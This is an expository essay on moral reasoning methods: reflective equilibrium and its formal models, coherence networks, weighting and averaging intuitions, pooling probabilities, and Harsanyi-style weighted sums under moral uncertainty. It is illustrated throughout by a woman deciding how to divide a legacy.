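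They also ran the model from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95 per cent of these runs, the process ended at a position with the highest possible score. About 71 per cent of all the runs ended in what they call a full equilibrium, where the position must also contain exactly the commitments that the theory implies. In another 500 runs, they varied the weights at random instead, and the figures were 88 and about 57 per cent. These results show that the idea can be stated consistently, which some critics had doubted, but not that people who follow the method arrive at moral truths, since the model doesn't include anything that could make a commitment true.

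### Do people who start apart end up together?

Later simulations with the same model tested whether two people who start out disagreeing come to agree. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting points for each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of those led to only one. When each person in a pair could reach exactly one equilibrium, both reached the same one in 27 per cent of cases.

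The simulations also used a less strict test than complete agreement, checking how often two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people reached equilibrium, 7 per cent could do this with their starting commitments and 31 per cent with their final ones. Further simulations tried every possible starting point. For a typical set of arguments, 870 starting points led to equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria. The positions people can end up in are therefore limited, but for each sentence, some people still ended up accepting it and others denying it.

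Baumgaertner and Lassiter are more pessimistic. Their simulated people meet cases one at a time, as philosophers tend to, rather than all at once. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a limit on how many features other cases may differ in. With four features and a limit of one difference, for example, a principle covers five cases. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person uses one of the four moves described above.

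Each group had ten of these people. When they started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They could diverge even when they started with the same principle and intuitions, because they dealt with misfits differently and each choice limited the later ones. Having more intuitions made them diverge more, since they had more misfits to resolve. They converged well only when they shared nearly everything, including the order in which they considered the cases and the way they tended to deal with conflict.

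The model probably exaggerates the problem in two ways. The simulated people never reopen a case they have decided, though reflective equilibrium allows it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this choice to guarantee that each person would reach an equilibrium. The simulated people also never talk to each other, and the researchers suspect that conversation would bring their views together faster. But neither feature is needed for the central point, that two people can apply the method without a mistake from the same starting point and still end up disagreeing.

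Nobody can yet say how well the method performs in general. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings. They declined to draw a general conclusion because the results depended heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

### Coherence as a network

Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, developed a different account of coherence. He starts with a set of elements, such as beliefs, principles and possible actions, and divides them into those to accept and those to reject. A positive constraint links two elements that fit together, and a person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative constraint links two elements that conflict, and a person satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most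 coherent division is the one that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

Suppose the woman links "family first" with giving to her relatives (weight 3) and "equal concern" with giving to strangers (weight 2), and puts a negative constraint between the two principles (weight 4). If she accepts "family first" and giving to her relatives, and rejects the other two elements, she satisfies all three constraints, for a total of 9. If she does the opposite, she also gets 9. This would happen with any weights, because swapping everything accepted with everything rejected doesn't change which constraints are satisfied. Coherence alone therefore can't favour a set of beliefs over its opposite, so Thagard gives some elements, such as reports of observations, a degree of acceptability of their own. In ethics, somebody has to decide which judgements deserve that advantage.

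Beisbart and colleagues object that accounts like Thagard's measure coherence without separating commitments from theory, so they leave out the back-and-forth adjustment between the two. The description is fair, but the omission may not be a serious fault if, as Rawls thought, considered judgements can be general.

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik describes a simpler network. Each idea has a positive or negative value, and each connection has a weight. The value of an idea should equal the weighted sum of its neighbours. For example, if murder has a value of −10 and someone connects abortion to murder with a weight of 2, that connection contributes −20 to her view of abortion. For someone who sees no connection, the weight is 0, so the argument that abortion is wrong because it is murder doesn't change his view.

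On this view, a person is out of equilibrium when an idea's value differs from the sum of its neighbours' values. Tomasik imagines a nature lover who values rainforest conservation at +10 and then learns how much animals suffer in the wild. The sum falls, but she still values conservation at +10. She then decides that unintentional suffering isn't bad, gives less weight to nature's unfairness, and finds some virtues in parasites, which brings the sum back to +10. But when someone asks her why malaria is bad for people if parasites are good, or why it is wrong for a drunk driver to kill someone by accident, she is out of equilibrium again.

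The example makes it hard to tell reflective equilibrium from rationalisation. She restored the balance by adjusting whatever conflicted with the conclusion she wanted, and Tomasik himself calls the process the resolution of cognitive dissonance. A defender would say that her equilibrium was too narrow, and that the wide method requires questions like those about malaria and drunk drivers. This seems right, but then her final view depends on who asks her questions and when they stop. The weights in such a network also cannot settle a conflict independently, since she may change them to get the answer she wants.

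Tomasik admits that his model is unfinished. If each idea were the sum of its neighbours in both directions, an idea with only one neighbour would always have the same value as that neighbour. He suggests that more connections, or different weights in each direction, might solve this.

### Many equilibria

Tomasik's main objection to reflective equilibrium is that its result isn't unique. Studying philosophy changes a brain differently from studying biology, and views a person encounters early may become fixed before she encounters competing ones. Someone using the method also has to decide which influences count as reflection. Reading arguments presumably counts and brain damage presumably doesn't, but psychedelic mushrooms and moving sermons are less clear cases. She can also ask what justifies her procedure for improving her views, and then what justifies her answer.

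Rawls accepted that one person might have several equilibria, and that which one she reached might depend on how her reflection went. David Lewis was content with this, and thought that philosophers should find out which equilibria survive examination and that each of us must then settle on one.

T. M. Scanlon gives a more practical reply. When two people reach different equilibria, they can go back to where they diverged and ask whether one of them chose worse there. The woman could compare her own two routes this way, and might decide that she gave up her first principle too quickly because she hadn't yet thought of the boat. If she finds nothing wrong with either route, Scanlon would say that both views are equally justified. He considers this pluralism rather than relativism, because it is still an objective judgement about how well each view stands up.

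That may be enough for the theory of justification, but it doesn't help the woman decide where to send the money if one equilibrium favours her relatives and the other favours strangers. Tomasik considers trying many starting points and procedures, seeing which equilibria are common, and perhaps giving those more weight. But how common each equilibrium is would depend on which starting points were included. He expects that most minds produced by evolution would end up wanting to reduce suffering, while among arbitrary possible minds, those that wanted to increase it might be about as numerous as those that wanted to reduce it. So anyone who averages over equilibria must first decide whose starting points count.

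### Bad starting points

Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in her initial moral beliefs is no evidence that they deserve it. If they don't, making them coherent may only produce a more coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgement is that we ought to kill people at random. He can be calm, well informed and disinterested, and so meet all of Rawls's conditions. Peter Singer objects more specifically that the method gives a central role to judgements that evolution may explain away.

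Defenders reply that bad judgements should lose out during reflection. To exclude them beforehand, we would need moral standards that we haven't yet examined. If Singer's argument persuades the woman, she can discard the judgements he distrusts, and his argument becomes one of her background theories. Singer thinks that a method that can absorb any criticism in this way is close to empty. Scanlon largely agrees, but he points out that the method does rule out declaring any class of judgements justified, or excluding any class, before we begin.

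This reply works well for someone with mixed intuitions, whose better judgements can correct her worse ones, but it does little to correct a man whose judgements all support random killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still gets unreasonable results. The comparison shows that other methods can fail in the same way. But scientists can usually make a new observation that doesn't depend on the creationist's beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether ethics has anything similar.

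One response is to require more than coherence. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that coherence alone doesn't make a position a reflective equilibrium. Catherine Elgin, whose account is similar, holds that some of the commitments supporting the position must have been independently credible from the start. Faithfulness has a related role in the formal model, but the model treats all starting commitments alike. Beisbart and colleagues note that one could give firmer commitments more weight. That would again mean assigning a number to each intuition, and the woman would still have to justify those numbers.

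Brandt also complained that the method is too conservative, because people end up close to where they began. In the model, how close they end up depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Setting it to zero would remove the bias towards her starting point, but "family first" and "equal concern" would then both get a perfect score. So would a position made up of the opposite of one of her starting judgements and whatever followed from it. The method therefore needs some conservatism if its answer is to depend on her own views at all. Rawls did not require much. He allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically, and Michael DePaul compares such changes to a conversion.

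### People from different cultures

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill argues that reflective equilibrium fails where cultures differ. Research on moral foundations suggests one reason it might. If one person's considered judgements are mostly about harm and fairness, and another's are also about purity and authority, each can reach an equilibrium that the other finds unacceptable. Scanlon's advice to go back to the point where they began to disagree doesn't help much if their judgements differed from the start.

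Two people whose intuitions conflict may still influence each other. Wide reflective equilibrium requires each to consider the other's principles, the arguments for them, and how the other was brought up. Someone who learns that her disgust at a foreign custom depends on where she was born may decide to trust it less. But she may also keep her view after examining all this carefully, and the method then gives her no further reason to change it.

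In his later work, Rawls looked for a more limited agreement. He hoped that people with different religions and moral theories could support the same political principles for their own reasons, without having to accept each other's. He called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Christian might defend religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, while a utilitarian might defend it because persecution causes misery.

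People can reach an overlapping consensus only where their conclusions already overlap or can be brought to overlap. After long reflection, the woman's neighbours may think the whole legacy belongs to her family, while an aid worker who has reflected just as carefully may think it all belongs to strangers. Perhaps they would agree only that the decision is hers.

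## Can intuitions be averaged like noisy measurements?

Reflective equilibrium may require the woman with the legacy to give up some of her intuitions altogether. If each option has a true moral value and each of her intuitions measures that value with some error, she could instead average them, like the readings of several thermometers in one room. Statistics would then give her a rule for setting the weights, which she has lacked so far.

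### Weighting by reliability

The variance of a set of readings measures how widely they scatter. It is the average squared distance of the readings from their mean. Suppose one intuition gives an act a score of 8 and has a variance of 1, while another gives it 2 and has a variance of 4. Suppose also that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average then weights each reading by 1 divided by its variance. That gives weights of 1 and 0.25, or 0.8 and 0.2 once we rescale them to add up to 1:

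(0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 2) = 6.8

Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. The variance of the result is (0.8² × 1) + (0.2² × 4) = 0.8, which is lower than either reading's variance. With equal weights, the average would be 5 and its variance 1.25, so using the first intuition alone would be better.

By this rule, the woman's weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are correct if her intuition about custom has twice the variance of each of the other two. To find out, she could score the same options on many days, in different moods and with different wording, and see how much each score varies. But this test would miss a constant error, like that of a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high. Engineers detect such errors by putting the thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature they already know. The closest equivalent in ethics is a judgement that hardly anyone now doubts, such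 as that slavery is wrong. She could distrust any source that gets this wrong, but she would be checking intuitions against another intuition, and a source that is reliable about slavery might still be unreliable about legacies.

### Errors with a common cause

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If n readings have the same variance and independent errors, the variance of their mean is the single variance divided by n. Errors with a common cause cancel less well. If the errors of every pair of readings have a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

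Variance of the mean = single variance × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

The extra term comes from the n × (n − 1) ordered pairs that n readings form. Each pair adds r times the variance of a single reading to the variance of the sum. The table shows how much of a single reading's variance remains after averaging.

| Number of readings | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
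| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.3 |

When readings have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, averaging ten of them removes 63 per cent of the variance, and adding ninety more removes only another 6 per cent. Even averaging an unlimited number would reduce the variance no more than averaging about 3.3 independent readings.

People in the same town have much the same evolutionary history, schooling and local customs, so a survey of a hundred neighbours may contain far less information than it seems to. Suppose the woman has asked ten neighbours whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. An eleventh neighbour would reduce the variance from 0.37 to 0.364. An equally reliable foreigner, with errors independent of theirs, would reduce it to 0.27 if she weighted the answers correctly.

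Her own columns have the same problem, since her sense of duty to kin and her town's custom probably share some causes. Suppose the errors in those two columns have a correlation of 0.5, and the errors in equal concern are independent of both. If custom has twice the variance of the others, as her weights imply, the most accurate weights are about 0.42 for kin, 0.49 for equal concern and 0.09 for custom. Custom loses more than half its weight because it largely repeats kin, less accurately. Giving everything to distant strangers now scores 5.5 and giving everything to her relatives scores 5.2, whereas the relatives won with her original weights. But I invented the correlation of 0.5, and she can't measure the real one, because she would need to know the right answers to know how far her intuitions are wrong.

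Averaging does not remove a bias that every reading shares. If giving to relatives really deserves a 5 and everyone's intuition is 2 points too high, the average of a million people's scores will be very close to 7 and will look extremely precise. If natural selection gave all humans an unjustified preference for kin, asking more people would only make the woman more confident in a mistake.

### Simple principles for noisy intuitions

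People also look for principles that cover their intuitions about many different cases. Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares this search to drawing a curve through scattered points on a graph. Each point is an intuition about a case, and the curve is a set of principles. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point, while a straight line will usually miss many of them. The bends may be real if the points are accurate, but if the points contain large errors, the bends mostly follow those errors and the straight line may be a better guide to new cases.

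Hanson describes reflective equilibrium as a Bayesian version of this process. Each candidate set of principles has a prior, which is how likely we thought it was before considering the cases, and a likelihood, which is how probable our intuitions would be if it were true. We multiply the two and choose the candidate with the highest result.

For example, suppose a simple principle agrees with seven of our ten intuitions and a complicated one agrees with all ten. Before considering the cases, we thought the simple principle was 20 times as likely to be true. If each intuition has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, each of the three cases on which the principles differ favours the complicated one by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Together they favour it by 19³, or 6,859 to 1, which easily outweighs our initial 20 to 1 odds for the simple one. If each intuition has a 30 per cent chance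 of being wrong, each case favours the complicated principle by only 7 to 3, and the three together by about 12.7 to 1, so the simple principle is still more likely to be true.

The calculation depends on the prior. If we had thought the two principles equally likely, the complicated one would have come out more probable at any error rate below one half. One reason to favour simple principles is that there are far more complicated ones, so each complicated principle can have only a small share of our confidence. This makes any particular complicated principle unlikely, but it doesn't show that the truth is simple, and a pluralist such as Ross or Nagel might expect it to be complicated.

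Hanson adds that people with similar intuitions can reach different equilibria because they have different priors or expect different amounts of error. Someone with a strong prior who expects large, correlated errors will end up close to that prior, while someone who expects few errors and has no preference for simplicity will keep nearly all her intuitions.

Hanson's example is health care. He argues that people evolved to look after the sick partly to show loyalty to their allies, and don't realise this. He therefore distrusts the intuition that health care should follow special rules. He would find principles that fit our intuitions about other parts of life and extend them to medicine, like someone drawing a curve through the part of a graph where the data are bad. This makes sense if the other intuitions are more reliable. But if health care really is morally special, the method will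 miss that.

Hanson applies the argument to an extreme case in a blog post, *Minimal Morality*, where he asks what we should believe if our intuitions contain very large errors. He looks for the simplest pattern in them and finds it in trivial cases. If you drop your pencil and want it back, it is fine to pick it up. If you have an itch and nobody will mind, it is fine to scratch. In millions of such cases, it seems good for people to get what they want when no one else cares. He infers that an outcome is better the more each person wants it. This is close to economists' idea of efficiency and to preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. He thinks it also covers much of what rules such as "don't lie" require, because people usually defend such rules by saying, for example, that lies harm the deceived more than they benefit the liars.

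Readers objected that picking up a pencil isn't a moral matter, and that the examples support egoism equally well, since in each a person acts on her own wants. Hanson answered that Joe usually thinks it is good for Ann to get what she wants too. That is fair, but people mostly argue about cases where Joe and Ann want incompatible things. For example, the woman's relatives and the distant strangers both want her money. Under preference utilitarianism, she should probably give it to the strangers, whose needs are more urgent. But if we measure wants by what people would pay, both gifts are equally efficient, because a dollar is worth a dollar to whoever receives it. So she still has to choose, even under this very simple morality.

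Critics also raised outlandish cases, including one about trillions of Nazis. In a comment on the economics website Econlib (2009), Hanson replied that he wasn't very confident in his general rule, but was even less confident in most intuitions about specific cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers some support for this doubt. He suggests that even deeply held moral beliefs may come from mental shortcuts that sometimes produce mistakes. But Hanson built his rule from intuitions about specific cases. He can claim that a pattern across millions of them is more reliable than any single one only if they don't all share the same error. He accepts that correlated errors should make us warier of such patterns.

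### Averaging similar cases

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson that moral reasoning contains many errors, but he thinks human values are complicated. He expects people who adopt a few simple principles to rationalise, forcing their real values to fit. He also points out that statisticians can reduce noise without assuming a simple curve, for example by averaging the ten nearest observed points to estimate the value at a new one. Such methods are nonparametric, meaning they assume little about the curve's shape, and Yudkowsky calls his proposal nonparametric ethics.

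The woman could average her intuitions by recalling ten similar decisions about windfalls. Suppose she thought in seven of them that half the money should go to relatives, and in the other three that none should. The average is 35 per cent, and she could give her relatives that much without holding any principle about families.

Yudkowsky's example is equality before the law. Judges who could tailor every verdict to the person in front of them would probably favour their friends. We can reduce this favouritism by requiring judges to treat similar cases similarly, even if we think a perfect judge would sometimes make exceptions. The laws can still be complicated.

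But somebody has to decide which cases are similar. Two acts can differ only in whether the other person consented, and that may make one harmless and the other a serious wrong. If we average our intuitions about the two, we get both wrong. To avoid this we must already know that consent matters, which is close to having a principle. Similar cases are also likely to provoke the same mistake. If the errors in the woman's ten intuitions about windfalls have a correlation of 0.3, averaging them leaves 37 per cent of the variance, and if she is too partial to her family in all ten, averaging does not remove that bias.

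Hanson replied that a nonparametric method has to allow for noise too. Suppose a billion noisy intuitions contain as much information as a thousand clear ones. We could fit a set of principles with about a thousand adjustable parts, or we could average the million intuitions nearest to each new case. If the billion contain only as much information as ten clear ones, we need to fit principles with only ten adjustable parts or average the nearest hundred million intuitions.

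On this view, people can more easily state and remember the principles and check whether somebody is following them. Hanson thinks this is important because much of morality consists of social norms, which people enforce by reward and punishment. He also doubts that people make fewer mistakes applying a nonparametric method than applying a principle.

Yudkowsky conceded that if twenty points lie nearly in a straight line, we should use the line. He also agreed that nearest neighbours don't help with a case unlike any we have seen. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much information our intuitions contain. The nonparametric method seems better suited to familiar decisions, where people have made many similar judgements, than to population ethics, where nobody has had to choose between A and B.

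### Counterexamples and overfitting

Philosophers often reject a principle because of one convincing counterexample. In the calculation above, a single counterexample made the simple principle 19 times less likely relative to its rival when 5 per cent of intuitions were wrong, but only 2.3 times less likely when 30 per cent were wrong. Beckstead (2013), in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, uses this kind of Bayesian reasoning to argue that we should judge a moral view by the whole classes of cases it gets right or wrong, rather than dismiss it because of a few counterexamples.

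Beckstead argues that people change their confidence gradually when they think about mathematics, as they do when they make observations. A student who hasn't seen the proof of a theorem can become more confident in it by trying examples. This answers the objection that moral philosophy shouldn't follow rules for handling observations because it proceeds by pure thought.

Beckstead also recommends being especially suspicious of an intuition if it fits the pattern of a known bias, even when we feel sure that bias isn't the cause, or if it belongs to an inconsistent set of firm convictions. The three judgements in Parfit's paradox form such a set if we assume that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead's advice therefore lowers our confidence in each of them, but if it lowers all three equally, which one we give up will depend on our priors. Those priors come at least partly from our sense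 of which general principles are plausible, which is also a kind of intuition.

A philosopher who revises her principle after every counterexample may make the error statisticians call overfitting. This means adding so many adjustable parts to a model that it fits the errors in the data as well as the truth. Such a model matches past cases closely but predicts new ones badly. Powers warns in *Moral Overfitting* that nothing in the standard practice of ethics guards against this.

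Powers illustrates the danger with Kant, who held that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. This principle applies to everyone, but Kant also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. To make the principle fit that judgement, we would have to add a special clause about husbands. The longer version would match the opinions of Kant's neighbours, but it would also justify inequality between men and women at work and in public life. Powers suggests that even if Kant had no way of seeing that his neighbours were wrong, he could have noticed that he needed an ad hoc clause to agree with them.

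Scientists often check for overfitting by holding back some of their data, building a model from the rest and seeing whether it predicts the data they held back. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, because we don't know which judgements to hold back or whether we have enough good ones to spare. Even if the woman's principle predicted intuitions she had held back, she would learn that it described her moral sense well, but such a description can include all her prejudices.

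Powers instead recommends choosing cases more carefully. We can produce the basic trolley cases from a simple rule, by describing situations in which someone can harm one person to save many. Frances Kamm's tractor case is harder to produce this way. In it, a tractor is also heading for the five people, and if we divert the trolley, it will hit someone whose body stops the tractor. Powers thinks we should be more willing to revise a principle to fit the basic cases than to fit the tractor case. This would prevent some overfitting, but a strange case can also separate two considerations that ordinary cases always combine. Powers accepts that some complicated cases may be important for other reasons.

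### Pooling probabilities

People can also average their estimates of the probability that an act is wrong. Suppose the woman asks two friends whether it would be wrong to give everything to her relatives. One puts the probability at 0.5 and the other at 0.01. The arithmetic mean is 0.255.

The other common method works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The first friend's odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, and the second's are 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0101. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.1005. We turn these odds back into a probability by dividing them by one more than themselves:

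0.1005 ÷ 1.1005 = 0.09 (approximately)

The two methods differ most when one person is nearly certain. If the second friend had said 0.001, the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed, at 0.2505, while the geometric mean of odds would have given about 0.03. The geometric mean's sensitivity is an advantage if the second friend knows something the first doesn't.

The geometric method also gives the same answer whether people pool their opinions before or after they learn something new. Suppose both friends hear that the woman once promised some of the money to a charity, and both think this news is four times as likely if the gift would be wrong. Each friend multiplies their odds by 4, and the geometric method gives a pooled probability of about 0.29 in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 0.58 if they pool first and 0.42 if they pool afterwards. This argument assumes that the friends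 agree about how strong the evidence is, but people in moral disputes often disagree about that.

There is also evidence from forecasting. Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the predictions of about 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. They scored each method by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It did even better when they moved the pooled odds closer to certainty.

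On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the average error score was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. When newer forecasts counted for more, the scores fell to 0.116 and 0.122, so the weights mattered more than the choice of formula. Pushing the odds towards certainty brought no clear improvement. An older experiment with trivia questions found little difference between the methods, perhaps because few of its probabilities were extreme.

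These results may not carry over to ethics, because nobody can ever score a moral forecast. As Powers notes, we can check a weather forecast by looking at the sky, but there is nothing so obvious to look at when we want to know whether to divert a trolley. Scoring also lets us identify overconfident forecasters and trust them less, but we can't identify moral dogmatists this way. The geometric method could let the most dogmatic person decide, because if one friend says that the probability of wrongdoing is exactly 0, the method gives 0 whatever the other friend thinks.

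In some cases, the arithmetic mean is the right method for a different reason. Suppose the woman divides her confidence equally between two moral theories and is sure that one of them is true. The probability that the gift is wrong is 0.5 if the first theory is true and 0.01 if the second is. By the rules of probability, her overall probability that the gift is wrong must be (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.255. She is working out what her own opinion implies rather than pooling two people's opinions.

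### Is there one quantity to measure?

All of this assumes that the intuitions are estimates of the same thing. If they aren't, averaging them is like averaging a room's temperature with its air pressure. The legacy table gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose that every day for a month, the woman scores the option of giving everything to her relatives, and that her scores for kin and for equal concern each have a variance of 1. If both scores were estimates of one quantity with only these errors, they would typically differ by about 1.4 points, but they differ by 9. At least one of them may have a large constant bias, which averaging can't remove, or both may be accurate measures of different values.

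A reader of *Minimal Morality* objected that if no answer is objectively right, there is no error to reduce. But anti-realists can still treat the woman's intuitions as estimates of the right choice if they define it as the one she would endorse after full reflection. She can partly check her intuitions by writing them down and seeing years later which kinds she still endorses. Hanson suggests that a moral sceptic could similarly take moral talk to be about something that people's wants have in common.

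If her intuitions don't all measure a single quantity, inverse-variance weighting has no justification and can give perverse results. The woman's feelings about her brother may change from week to week, while her mild respect for local custom stays the same. The formula would then give custom more weight, even if she cares far more about her brother.

She could still use averaging within each column. When she scores how well an option fulfils her duty to kin, tiredness or an odd choice of words can distort any single score, whether or not there are moral facts. If she scores it on ten days and takes the mean, she will have a steadier number for the table. But however often she repeats this, she won't find out how many points of equal concern she should give up for one point of duty to kin.

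## When does a weighted average of values make sense?

The woman's weights already fix how many points of equal concern she should give up for one point of duty to kin. Both values have a weight of 0.4, so the answer is one. Custom has half that weight, so a point of either is worth two points of custom. At these rates, her options score:

All to relatives = (0.4 × 10) + (0.4 × 1) + (0.2 × 6) = 5.6  
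Split = (0.4 × 5) + (0.4 × 5) + (0.2 × 5) = 5.0  
All to distant strangers = (0.4 × 1) + (0.4 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 4.8

Now suppose she had scored equal concern out of 20 instead of 10. Every score in that column doubles, so relatives get 2, strangers 20 and the split 10. If she keeps the same weights, giving to relatives scores 6.0, the split 7.0 and giving to strangers 8.8. The change of scale has reversed the order, even though the options and her feelings about them are the same.

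A weight is an exchange rate, like a price per kilo, which she would have to halve if she started measuring in half-kilos. Likewise, halving the weight on equal concern to 0.2 restores the original scores. Judging that two values matter equally is therefore not enough to set their weights. She has to compare definite amounts, for example by asking whether she would rather raise kin from 1 to 10 or equal concern from 1 to 10. If the two improvements seem equally important, equal weights are right for those two scales.

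A weighted average needs a common unit, but not a common zero point. Adding 5 to every score in one column raises all three options by the same amount and leaves their order alone. (This is no longer true when she multiplies values instead of adding them.)

### When values can be added

Even when values share a common unit, adding them assumes that how much of one you would trade for another doesn't depend on the rest. Suppose a woman's town looks after its poor as long as people keep up its customs. When custom scores high, her relatives will manage without her, so she would give up 2 points of loyalty to kin for 2 of equal concern. When custom scores low, they have nobody else, so she would refuse the same trade. A weighted sum can't match both choices, because custom adds the same amount to both options in each comparison and so can't change which one scores higher.

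The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that this condition is nearly sufficient. Suppose at least three values matter, a person can rank every combination of them consistently, and small changes never cause sudden jumps in her ranking. If her trade-offs among some of the values never depend on the levels of the rest, then each value can be scored so that the option she ranks higher always has the higher total. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned the condition into a practical test in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Before adding up scores, the person checks whether her trade-offs between two goals would change if the other goals were met more or less fully.

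Debreu's total doesn't have to be a weighted average of the scores she first wrote down. Going from 1 to 2 on equal concern might matter much more to her than going from 9 to 10. If she takes the square root of each score before weighting it, which makes each point count for more at the low end of the scale, the split comes first with 2.24, ahead of relatives with 2.15 and strangers with 1.95. The total is still a sum with the same weights. A weighted average of the raw scores is right only if every point in a column is worth the same.

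Adding also implies that enough of one value can make up for any loss of another. Someone who holds that no amount of kindness can justify a lie rejects this. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, weights of 0.91 for honesty and 0.09 for kindness can still match her view, because one point of honesty (0.91) outweighs the largest possible difference in kindness (nine points, or 0.81). But if honesty can vary by smaller and smaller fractions, then under any fixed positive weights, some losses of honesty will be small enough for a gain in kindness to outweigh them.

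### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached the weighted sum by a different route, through choices that involve chance. He was writing about combining the welfare of different people, but the argument also works for values. A lottery is an option whose outcome is uncertain, and its expected score is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

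- Each value ranks lotteries by their expected score on that value.
- The overall ranking also goes by an expected score, on some scale of its own.
- If every value ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the overall ranking does so too. This is the Pareto condition.

The overall score is therefore a weighted sum of the scores on the separate values, plus a constant, and no weight needs to be negative.

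If two lotteries have the same expected score on every value, then each value ranks them equally, and by the Pareto condition the overall ranking must too. A lottery's overall score therefore depends only on its expected scores on the separate values.

Suppose the woman tosses a coin to decide whether her relatives or the strangers get everything. The expected scores are halfway between those of the two outcomes, at 5.5 for kin, 5.5 for equal concern and 4 for custom. By the second assumption, the overall score of the coin toss must also be halfway between the overall scores of the two outcomes. The same reasoning applies to any two options and any probabilities, so when the separate scores move a third of the way from one set to another, the overall score moves a third of the way too. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this. The Pareto condition then rules out negative weights,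 because with a negative weight an option could drop in the overall ranking by doing better on one value and no worse on the rest.

The theorem also gives the scores a precise meaning. The split can score 5 for kin only if, considering only kin, she would be indifferent between splitting the money and a gamble with a 4 in 9 chance that her relatives get everything and a 5 in 9 chance that strangers do. With her weights, the coin toss scores 5.2 and the split scores 5.0. If she would still rather split the money, she should probably score the split higher.

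Or she might reject one of the assumptions. Suppose two equally needy cousins both want an heirloom. Giving it to either is equally good, so by the second assumption tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond objected that tossing the coin is fairer. A defender can add a column for fairness, so that winning the heirloom in a toss is a different outcome from being handed it. This works, but the theorem constrains her very little if she can add a column whenever she dislikes the result.

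People's choices about money also break the assumption about expected scores. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No way of scoring the three sums fits both choices. Even if this pattern is a mistake, a moral theory built to match ordinary intuitions may well contain it.

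*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) applies the theorem to a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is correct, with each theory taking the place of a value. It concludes that any rational way of deciding must give the same verdicts as some weighted sum of the theories' scores, even if the person never calculates one.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Hänni and Popper point out that the converse also holds, so any non-negative weights satisfy the assumptions, including a weight of 1 for one theory and 0 for all the others. Whenever two theories disagree about a choice, some weights favour each side. The theorem only requires her to use the same weights every time. Suppose she considers just kin and equal concern, and prefers giving everything to her relatives (10 for kin and 1 for equal concern) to giving everything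 to strangers (1 and 10). This means she gives kin the larger weight. If she then prefers an option with 4 for kin and 6 for equal concern to one with 6 and 4, she gives kin the smaller weight. The theorem allows either preference alone, but not both, because they require different weights.

### When the columns are rival theories

If the columns are rival theories, there is an obvious candidate for the weights, which is how likely the person thinks each theory is to be true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this as the default. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness, and they recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

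Expected choiceworthiness = (probability of theory 1 × its score) + (probability of theory 2 × its score) + …

Hänni and Popper illustrate the rule with a meal. Eating meat gives the diner 10 units of welfare and costs the animal 100. The diner is 80 per cent sure that animal welfare doesn't matter, which makes the meal worth 10, and 20 per cent sure that it matters as much as human welfare, which makes the meal worth −90. The expected choiceworthiness of eating meat is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −90) = −10. Not eating it scores 0, so she should abstain, even though she thinks eating meat is probably fine.

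The rule can even recommend an option that is certain to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a doctor, Susan, deciding how to use a medicine, who thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees matter a great deal or not at all. One option is extremely wrong if they matter, and another is extremely wrong if they don't. A third is slightly wrong either way. If "extremely wrong" is −100 and "slightly wrong" is −10, the first two options each have an expected score of −50 and the third has −10. Choosing the third seems sensible, but someone who always follows the moral theory she finds most plausible, or picks the option most likely to be right, would never choose it.

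They mainly argue that we already handle other kinds of uncertainty this way. Most people don't know the thousandth digit of π, even though it could not have been different. If a bet pays $1 when that digit is a 7, it is reasonable for them to pay up to 10 cents for it. A person may also be unsure whether chickens count as persons without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens can feel or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

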